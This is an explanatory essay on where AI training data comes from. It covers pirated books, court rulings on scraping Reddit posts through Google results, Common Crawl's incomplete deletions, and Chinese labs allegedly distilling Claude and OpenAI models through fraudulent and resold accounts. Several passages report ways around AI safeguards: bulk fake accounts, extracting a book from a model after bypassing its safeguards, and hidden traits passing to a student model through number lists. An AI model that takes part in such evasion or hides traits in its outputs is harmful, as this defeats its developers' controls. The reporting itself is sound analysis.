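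The reply is that downloading and training are two uses, and a good reason for one does not excuse the other. Alsup doubted that any developer could show it needed to pirate a book that was on sale. Anthropic later bought millions of books, which supports him. Copyright is also supposed to prevent the loss of the price of a copy, and that loss adds up over seven million files. If the source made no difference, a developer would save money by letting someone else do the pirating and would have no reason to ask where the files came from.

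The reply is strongest against a developer that keeps the books, as Anthropic did. If a developer downloads a file, trains on it once and deletes it, the reply is weaker because the download has little purpose apart from training. The appeal courts will have to decide whether the download and the training count as one use or two in that case.

The *Ross* case shows that a lawful source may not be enough either. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross acted in bad faith by turning to LegalEase after being refused a licence, as the law firm Stevens & Lee reported in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted ...* (2026). But the Third Circuit's objection that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw would apply equally to a developer with a paid subscription.

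*Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares statutes and codes that address whether AI developers need lawful access to the works they copy. Singapore allows computational analysis of copyrighted works, including for commercial purposes, if the user has lawful access to them. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks makers of general-purpose models to copy only lawfully accessible works when they crawl the web. Japan is the most permissive, and reportedly allows training even on material from illegal sites. The same Books3 download could therefore break the rules in Singapore and be acceptable in Japan.

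### Suing the people who supply or host the data

In most of these disputes the authors sued the developer. They could also sue people upstream, since anyone who compiles and publishes a collection of pirated books is copying and distributing them directly. But an individual like Presser is unlikely to have the money to pay thousands of authors, and the operators of shadow libraries often hide their identities. A large host such as Hugging Face is easier to find and better able to pay, but a recent Supreme Court decision has made such hosts harder to sue.

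In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies sued an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were pirating music. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion in 2019, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service for infringement. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

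*Cox* was about internet connections, so its effect on dataset hosts has to be inferred. Hugging Face stores a vast range of lawful material, so it would be hard to argue that the service is tailored to piracy. An author would probably struggle to hold Hugging Face liable for contributing to other people's downloads of a pirated dataset, even if it had received a complaint, unless it had promoted the dataset. *Cox* would not protect a site set up to distribute pirated books. It also would not protect a host that chose the books and made the copies itself, because the case concerns liability for what other people do.

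Authors can still sue a company under a separate rule, vicarious liability, if it profits directly from infringement and has the power to stop it. They can also send takedown notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host that removes infringing material promptly after a notice is safe from damages. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, objected that companies now have little reason to earn that protection. If she is right, American hosts may become slower to take down datasets like Books3.

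Because hosts are harder to sue, authors depend more on claims against developers, which require proof of copying. Thomson Reuters could compare 25,000 written memos with its own headnotes, and the plaintiffs in *Bartz* had Anthropic's records of its downloads, so neither had to prove anything from the finished model's behaviour. Without such records, an author has to look for traces of the book in the model itself, which is much harder.

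## Reddit posts scraped from Google results and resold

Reddit traced its own material without a developer's records by planting a post that only Google could find and checking where the text appeared. It used the result in *Reddit v. SerpApi*, the lawsuit it filed in New York in October 2025 against three scraping companies and the AI company Perplexity.

### From Reddit to Google to Perplexity

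Reddit's users own their posts but give Reddit a non-exclusive licence that lets it license them to others. Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to the posts, and it forbids anyone to collect them automatically or train models on them without its agreement. To enforce this, it limits how many pages one internet address can request and uses CAPTCHAs, puzzles that block automated programs.

Google shows extracts from Reddit posts on its results pages. In January 2025 it began protecting those pages with SearchGuard, which gives each visitor's browser a test that automated programs should fail. According to Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), three companies that cannot scrape Reddit directly get past SearchGuard by disguising automated queries as ordinary searches, then sell access to the results. They are SerpApi in Texas, Oxylabs in Lithuania and AWMProxy, which Reddit calls a former Russian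 botnet (a network of hijacked computers). SerpApi publicly lists Perplexity, whose "answer engine" writes answers from web sources, as a customer.

According to traffic figures Reddit subpoenaed from Google, the three companies retrieved about 3.1 billion results pages containing Reddit material between 1 and 13 July 2025. SerpApi retrieved 1.8 billion of them. These totals cover all the scrapers' customers, so they do not show how much Reddit material went to Perplexity.

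The planted post is better evidence about Perplexity. Reddit made it reachable by Google's crawler but impossible to find anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine was giving users its contents. The text almost certainly came through Google's results pages, since neither an older copy nor a lucky guess could explain this. The test does not show which company did the scraping or how often it happened.

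The test worked quickly because Perplexity looks up text when it answers a question. Reddit alleges that Perplexity stores text from Reddit and other sources in a database. When a user asks a question, the system finds relevant passages and passes them to another company's language model, which writes the answer. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Training instead adjusts a model's internal numbers and keeps no copy of the text to consult, so a single planted post would be much harder to find in a trained model, although researchers have devised statistical marks for that purpose. Retrieval also allows a simpler remedy, because a company can delete posts from a database without changing the model.

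In 2024 Perplexity told Reddit that it did not train models on Reddit's posts. The lawsuit still matters for training because SerpApi advertises its service as a source of training data, and a customer can save search results for later use.

Perplexity also had clearer notice than most buyers. In May 2024 Reddit sent it a letter demanding that it stop using Reddit's posts commercially without a licence, however it obtained them. Perplexity replied that it would obey Reddit's robots.txt file, but Reddit alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose forty-fold. Although the letter gave Perplexity notice of the restriction, it could not make Perplexity a party to Reddit's terms.

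### Why website terms rarely bind later buyers

A website's terms of service bind only those who accept them, and even the scraper may not have accepted them. Two California rulings in 2024, both concerning the scraping company Bright Data, made this clear.

Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram, whose terms forbid it. In January 2024 the court ruled for Bright Data because Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, and the terms did not cover a logged-out visitor collecting public pages. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* reports that scrapers learned to stay logged out. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed a similar suit by X. He relied partly on *preemption*, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. X's users own their posts, and X could not use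 its terms to take over the control of copying that the law gives to authors.

A company that buys the scraped data has a weaker connection to the contract than Bright Data did, because Bright Data visited the sites, while its customer may never have seen a page that linked to the terms.

Courts have since divided over preemption. In March 2026 a federal judge in California held that copyright law did not override Reddit's contract and tort claims against Anthropic, and sent the case back to state court. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the decision makes user agreements more important in disputes over AI training. But Reddit accuses Anthropic of crawling its site directly, so Reddit can argue that Anthropic accepted the terms by visiting. It has no such argument against Perplexity over posts that came from Google, and it brought no contract claim in New York.

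### Suing over the lock instead of the contract

Reddit relied on section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, largely to protect films and software from piracy. Section 1201 forbids *circumventing*, or getting around without the copyright owner's authority, a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids trafficking in tools for getting around access controls and, in a separate provision, tools for getting around limits on copying.

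These bans apply whether or not the person who gets past the lock has agreed to anything, so a lock can restrict scrapers whom a site's terms do not bind. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, and statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act.

In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity argued that section 1201 does not make one company liable for another's circumvention and that merely buying scraped data is not a breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). It also said Reddit had not identified the kind of lock the law protects. Reddit amended its complaint and argued in its *Plaintiff’s Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that Perplexity itself got past SearchGuard by using SerpApi's tool.

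On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so he decided only that the conduct Reddit describes could break the law. The circumvention and conspiracy claims survive against both companies, and so does the claim that SerpApi trafficked in a tool for defeating access controls.

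Engelmayer dismissed the claim about copying controls because SearchGuard controls who can see a page but doesn't restrict how they use it afterwards. He also dismissed two state-law claims, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, because copyright law preempts them.

In a press release carried by The Salem News, SerpApi had argued that Reddit was the wrong plaintiff because it does not own the copyrights in users' posts, hold an exclusive licence to them, or control SearchGuard. Engelmayer replied that the statute lets any injured person sue. He found that Reddit had plausibly lost licence fees, since SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. He also found that Reddit's reputation had plausibly suffered, because users who write about illness or addiction rely on being able to delete their posts, and scraping defeats that protection. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi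 LLC*, a law firm's summary of the ruling, notes that he gave this last point particular attention.

He also rejected the argument that a lock controls nothing if any human visitor can read the page. He compared SearchGuard to a door that recognises a home's residents by their faces and stays shut for everyone else. A page that anyone can read for free may therefore still be legally closed to machines.

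### Running the queries and buying the file

Engelmayer rejected Perplexity's argument about buyers because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity did more than buy. He distinguished between supplying a circumvention tool, as SerpApi allegedly does, and using one. According to Reddit, Perplexity used one by setting the search parameters and running the queries itself. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a lawyer's note on the ruling, also ties Perplexity's liability to how it configured and conducted the searches.

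Suppose instead that a developer buys a file of Reddit posts that a scraper collected last year. The developer has not run any queries or bypassed any access controls. Section 1201 bans circumvention and the sale of tools for it, but does not expressly ban owning or using material that someone else obtained through circumvention. The conspiracy claim might apply to a developer that arranged the scraping in advance, but it would be hard to apply to one that bought a finished dataset from a catalogue.

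Copyright would still apply to the file, but it is a poor substitute here. Reddit can sue for infringement only over the tens of thousands of posts and comments it wrote itself and over how it selects and arranges users' posts. The users own the rest, and few of them have registered a copyright in a comment or could afford a lawsuit over one.

A developer that wants to reduce its risk under section 1201 therefore has a reason to let a supplier choose the queries and deliver the results as a file. Adding this intermediary makes no difference to Reddit or to the people who wrote the posts. Many arrangements fall between the two extremes, such as a standing order for every new post on a list of topics. Under such an order, the developer sets the parameters but runs no queries, and Engelmayer relied on both facts.

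### Google's own case against SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025, also under section 1201. Google's general counsel presented the suit as a defence of other people's copyrighted content in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (DeLaine Prado, 2025). Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026, eleven days before the Reddit ruling, and dismissed a revised version on 9 November. She and the judge in the Reddit case agreed on much of the law but reached different results.

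| Question | *Reddit v. SerpApi* | *Google v. SerpApi* |
|---|---|---|
| Does disguising automated queries to pass SearchGuard count as circumvention? | Yes, if the allegations are true | Yes, if the allegations are true |
| Can someone who does not own the copyright sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the search results copyrighted works? | Some extracts from Reddit posts may be | Ordinary results are not; licensed images might be |
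| Did the copyright owners authorise SearchGuard? | Plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google | Google did not allege enough to show it |

Gonzalez Rogers treated ordinary results, meaning links, snippets and facts about pages, as outside copyright, and she barred Google from bringing that part of the claim again. Engelmayer thought an extract of several sentences could be creative enough to protect, because the rule against copyright in short phrases is about names, titles and slogans. A scraper that collects the same results page could therefore break the law in New York but not in California.

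After the first dismissal, Google could still sue over licensed material, such as pictures in the information boxes beside its results. It refiled on 10 August and dropped its arguments about Google Shopping and Google Maps, according to *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Google now relied on permission from its Reddit licence, agreements with two unnamed partners, and its own privacy policy. SerpApi replied that none of the four mentions anti-bot technology. It added that the only works Google had identified were two old photographs of baseball players, both out of copyright.

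Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources in November. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) quotes the Reddit licence, which bars Google from letting third parties extract the licensed content and sell it independently. This term binds Google but not SerpApi, so Google tried to enforce it against SerpApi with a lock. Gonzalez Rogers held that the licence did not show the copyright owners had authorised that lock.

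Her November ruling makes Engelmayer's harder to defend. He had distinguished her July ruling partly because Google had alleged nothing about the terms of its licences, whereas Reddit had described specific terms. Google then described the terms of the Reddit licence and still lost. Reddit does have the advantages of a user agreement, in which the people who own the posts give it rights over them, and of owning some posts outright.

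Google had until 30 November 2026 to file a third version of its complaint, or the dismissal would become final. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. Meredith Rose of the nonprofit Public Knowledge, cited in The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself*, points out that in a third version Google would have to argue that its pages reproduce a great deal of copyrighted work, not all of which it has licensed. The owners of the unlicensed work could use that argument against Google.

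The damages rules are also poorly suited to scraping. SerpApi multiplied the $200 minimum per violation by Google's count of SerpApi's queries and got $7.06 trillion. Congress set that minimum with pirated films and software in mind, and a court may hesitate to read the ban on circumvention broadly if doing so could lead to damages that large.

### The antitrust counterclaims against Reddit

SerpApi countersued Reddit on 28 August 2026, arguing that Reddit uses its restrictions to sell exclusive access rather than to protect its users (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). Since 1 July 2024, SerpApi says, Reddit has served Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and every other search engine one that forbids it. Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant could no longer index new Reddit posts. On 4 July 2024, the consultancy Merj used Google's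 own testing tool to check the file that Google receives.

SerpApi brings two monopolisation claims under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and wants triple damages. It also asks the court to declare that Reddit has no section 1201 claim for the period before January 2025. For about six months, Reddit had shut out the other search engines but SearchGuard did not yet exist. SerpApi treats that gap as proof of a commercial motive. Reddit's lawyer told the judge that Reddit was not making section 1201 claims for 2024.

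That concession slightly weakens the evidence about Perplexity. Reddit took its forty-fold figure from an analysis published in April 2025, so some of the increase may predate the lock.

A commercial motive does not by itself make Reddit's conduct illegal, since owners of data may sell it to one customer and refuse another. SerpApi would also have to prove that Reddit has monopoly power in some market and unlawfully shut out rivals. SerpApi's better argument is about ownership. Under Reddit's privacy policy, users who post direct the company to share their words publicly, which makes it harder for Reddit to say that it blocks scrapers on their behalf. But users might accept that people can read their posts without wanting companies to collect them in bulk.

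### Robots.txt as a request

Most publishers have no equivalent of SearchGuard and rely on robots.txt, a file of requests that crawlers can choose to ignore. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of breaching section 1201 by ignoring its robots.txt file. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, held that robots.txt does not control access, and compared it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, describes this as the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

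A site that wants section 1201's protection therefore needs a barrier that machines have to get past. Robots.txt gives crawler operators clear notice of a restriction, but US law gives them little reason to obey it. EU law gives more weight to machine-readable opt-outs, although its treatment of pages crawled by someone else is more complicated.

Robots.txt is even weaker once a page has been copied and passed on. It applies to future visits, so a block does not affect copies made before the site added it. A developer can download an archive of old pages without consulting the file, which may have changed since the pages were copied.

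### Common Crawl and the pages publishers wanted removed

Common Crawl is the most important archive of this kind. In a 2024 report for the Mozilla Foundation, Stefan Baack examined 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. The organisation says its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so publishers can block it. Many now do, but blocking the crawler doesn't remove earlier copies from the archive, which go back more than a decade.

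In 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to delete those copies. The Rights Alliance, the Danish group that forced the withdrawal of Books3, did the same in 2024 for Danish news publishers. Common Crawl agreed to both requests. It later told the Rights Alliance that it had removed about half of the material, and it told another publisher that the work was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

Alex Reisner, who had identified the books in Books3, checked Common Crawl's archive and reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2025 that it still held large numbers of articles from the Times and the Danish publishers. Based on the storage system's modification dates, none of the files holding page content appeared to have changed since 2016. However, Common Crawl's public search tool showed no captures of nytimes.com for crawls that did contain Times articles. It gave the same false result in some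 crawls for more than 1,000 other domains, most of them publishers'.

Reisner also explained how paywalled articles got into the archive. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser, then run a script that hides the text from non-subscribers. CCBot saves the page without running the script, so it keeps the full article.

Common Crawl denied in a reply on its website that it had lied to publishers. It said that CCBot collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in to sites and does not use methods designed to evade restrictions. These statements are compatible with Reisner's account of the paywalls, because a crawler that never runs the paywall script does not need to evade it. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, had told Reisner that publishers who did not want their work on the internet should not have put it there.

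The reply is less convincing on deletion. Skrenta told Reisner that the archive's file format is meant to be immutable, which is hard to reconcile with messages reporting that removal was 80% complete. Common Crawl may have been removing pages from its search index but not from the stored files, which would also explain the false results. That would have helped publishers little, since developers download the files directly. Because of the false results, a publisher who used the search tool to check on its request would have concluded that Common Crawl had carried it out.

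Reisner reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Before that, it had depended almost entirely on one family's foundation. The donations make it harder to regard the archive as independent of the companies that train on it. They do not prove that Common Crawl kept the articles to please AI companies, since it had been archiving the web for about fifteen years before the donations arrived.

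Even a complete deletion from Common Crawl's archive would come too late for much of the material. Other organisations have filtered the archive into their own training sets, such as Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb, and developers have downloaded those too. A publisher would have to send each of them a separate request, and it cannot find out who holds a private copy.

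## Model outputs obtained through resold accounts

AI developers have similar trouble keeping track of the text their own models write. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using that text to build competing models. Chinese labs have allegedly obtained it anyway through account resellers and vendors of saved conversations.

### Distillation and the terms that forbid it

*Distillation* means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student to produce similar responses. Responses that include the teacher's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering, are especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer then trains the student to score higher. Developers routinely distil their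 own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

When a competitor trains on a model's outputs, the developer's main legal protection is its contract with the customer. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, so probably nobody owns the copyright in text that a model writes unaided. If any rights exist, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give them to the customer. Unlike Ana, who kept her copyright through three sales of her photograph, a developer has no copyright in its model's answers.

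### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It says the labs got around this by using services that open accounts in bulk under false identities and resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

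*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which resellers serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as the labs. Some of these individuals pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they sell logs of their customers' conversations to companies that train models.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, added four more companies and much larger numbers.

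| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
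| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

There are no new figures for SenseTime and MiniMax because their cases concern the resale market itself. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that logged users' conversations. It also says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose is to collect conversations for training.

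This route can also expose people's private data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved sessions, including names, contact details and company data, through Claude.

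OpenAI had made similar accusations in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February. Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes a passage alleging that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Google and xAI have accused Chinese companies too, as Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress in April.

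In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Some of their dates cannot be right. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and neither American model was available before August 2025. The mistake makes the advisory weaker as confirmation of the details, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

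The companies have said little about the accusations. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it reported Anthropic's accusation in June. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

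### Linking an account to a buyer

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts operated in sync and shared payment methods. Anthropic used the metadata to identify particular DeepSeek researchers and found that it matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

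This is fairly strong evidence of who was sending the requests, although Anthropic has published only its conclusions, not the account records. It is weaker evidence of what the labs did with the answers, because Anthropic cannot watch a competitor train a model. But some labs also used Claude to write or run parts of their training software, which probably let Anthropic see some of the training.

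Resellers make it harder to link model use to a particular lab. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account can serve several labs. If a lab buys saved conversations, it may have no account at all, and the developer sees only ordinary people asking ordinary questions. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive. SenseTime may have exposed itself by using Claude to write its distillation software.

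### Why developers rely on cutting off access

The terms of service bind whoever opened the account. That person may be a reseller using a false name, and a lab that bought transcripts from the reseller never agreed to the terms. A developer could still accuse the lab of inducing the reseller to break its contract, since the terms are public and a lab that pays for hidden access knows it is evading them. To collect damages, the developer would need a court with power over the lab or its assets. Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba is listed in New York and operates in the United States, which makes it easier to collect from than a lab with no business there.

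Other laws don't fit well either. Section 1201, which Reddit used against SerpApi, protects locks on copyrighted works, and a model's answers are probably not copyrighted. Trade secret law poorly fits answers that any paying customer can read, though it may suit reasoning that a developer keeps hidden. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that American computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably not enough against state-affiliated campaigns on this scale.

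Anthropic describes bans, blocked requests, identity checks and information-sharing, but mentions no lawsuit against the labs. It has also made Claude summarise its reasoning, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training. The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter the answers their models give to users suspected of distillation.

These measures have had some effect. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, after its cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a model from another American lab. But Alibaba moved quickly to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an unnamed person familiar with the matter says stronger safeguards are partly why Z.AI's next flagship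 model is late. New American limits on computing power could delay it further, so the effect of the safeguards is hard to isolate.

Uren expects the resale market to adapt to anything short of a total ban. The US government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models before lifting them at the end of June, and he thinks those controls would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they kept everyone out. Cutting off access also cannot undo training that has already happened. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies of the many Qwen models that Alibaba publishes.

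### American measures in 2026

Congress has considered several bills but had not passed the main one by mid-November. That bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, targets foreign adversaries that extract the key technical features of closed American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess such extraction and publish a list of those responsible, and would give it the power to sanction them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

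The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them, so the government could end up sanctioning foreign firms for breaking rules that no legislature approved. But such a law could penalise a lab that never signed the terms, which the terms themselves cannot do.

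*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) announced a bipartisan Senate bill in August. A milder House bill followed in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards, after defining a distillation attack in a way that excludes ordinary sharing between open models.

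In April, the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, promising to share information and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The strongest existing tool is probably the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Uren cites a Reuters report that the government had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still listed nobody over distillation by mid-October.

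### When a model writes the dataset

Distillers take a model's outputs against its owner's wishes, but an owner may also generate text to sell. Suppose a company trains a model on novels under a licence that forbids passing them on, has the model write a million new stories, and sells the stories as a dataset. The licence binds the company but not the buyer. Whether the novelists can object to the buyer's training depends mostly on how much of their wording appears in the stories.

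If the stories repeat or closely paraphrase protected passages, a buyer that trains on them copies those passages and needs permission or an exception, as with the memos that Ross bought. The novelists have no claim over a story that takes only their ideas or general style.

Courts disagree on whether a model is itself a copy of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because it does not store them. Even on the Munich court's view, the buyer of the stories does not have the model, so a novelist would still have to find protected wording in the stories themselves.

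Some models can reproduce long stretches of their training data. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. They were trying to extract a famous book, and a model asked for new stories would normally repeat far less. However, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested six ways of distilling language models and found that all six exposed some of the teacher's training data through the student, to varying degrees.

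A teacher model can also pass on traits that readers can't detect in its text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although the lists contained nothing about animals. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it matters most to developers that train successive versions of their own models.

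Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help a student model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about either subject, while the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it supports stricter controls, but the result is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost every task.

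Synthetic data can keep much of a source's value while containing little of the wording that copyright protects. A watermark might help a developer show where outputs came from, but it would not give the developer rights over them.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics object that companies that forbid training on their outputs trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. In covering Anthropic's complaint, Fortune (2026) mentioned that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, and CyberScoop noted that American developers face lawsuits from media organisations and artists. China's Ministry of Commerce accuses the United States of a different double standard, because American companies distil models too. OpenAI lists other companies' models among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data, though those companies' terms may well have allowed it.

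Anthropic answers that it objects only to covert distillation campaigns that rely on fraud, including stolen payment cards and login credentials, and not to distillation itself. A defender could add that Alsup approved training on books because the model learned to write something different, whereas a distilled chatbot does the same job as the original, which counted against Ross. But the comparison is limited, because the authors held copyrights and still lost on training, while developers want at least as much control over text they probably don't own.

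If distilled models lose their safeguards, a government has a safety reason to restrict distillation, whoever owns the outputs. Hansen argues that slowing distillation would also give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. These safety concerns justify restricting dangerous capabilities, but are a weaker reason to ban every competing product.

The fraud argument is most convincing against a lab that uses accounts opened with stolen cards, and less so against one that only buys transcripts. SenseTime allegedly paid for conversations that others had collected in breach of Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic itself had downloaded books that others had pirated. The users whose conversations the resellers sold without permission may have a stronger complaint than either company.

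## Federal Trade Commission orders on data brokers and on models built with wrongly shared data

People whose personal data is resold are usually worse off than Ana, because they own no copyright in a record of where their phones have been and have no contract with the buyer. In the United States they rely mostly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which enforces the general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices in section 5 of the FTC Act.

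A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A company that breaks its own privacy policy has deceived its customers, but a broker that never dealt with those customers has promised them nothing, so the FTC usually accuses it of unfairness.

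The brokers in these cases sold data mainly for advertising and tracking, not for AI training. Their settlements are still relevant to training because they set out what a buyer of second-hand data should check and several require companies to destroy models along with data.

### Consent that did not cover the sale

A phone app asks its user for permission to see the phone's location. The app, or advertising software inside it, passes the location to other companies, which sell it to brokers. The FTC's complaint against the Virginia broker Gravy Analytics, announced in December 2024, alleges that the broker paid little attention to the original permission. Gravy claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It collected none of them directly from phone users, and some of its suppliers had bought the data from others.

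Gravy knew it needed consent, so it sent its suppliers a questionnaire. One supplier described what it asked Europeans to agree to but did not mention Americans. Another said its apps asked for consent wherever "regulatory rules dictate" but did not explain where that was. A third said its users had agreed to share their data with named third parties, and Gravy knew it was not one of them. Gravy kept using the data from all three. A fourth supplier's users had agreed to marketing, ad targeting and analytics, but Gravy passed their data to its subsidiary Venntel for sale to government customers. Venntel did no checks of its own and relied on Gravy's.

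In Ana's case the developer could not have learned of the clause against AI training, but Gravy had the evidence in its files and ignored it. Gravy's customers were closer to the developer's position, since they received coordinates and device numbers without the questionnaires.

Mobilewalla, a broker based in Georgia, asked even less of its suppliers. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, its contracts required suppliers to obey the law but did not specifically require them to get consumers' consent. For each new supplier, Mobilewalla typically looked at the privacy notices of three to five apps, although some suppliers drew on thousands, and it never checked whether the notices had changed. It also kept data about phone users from advertising auctions it had lost.

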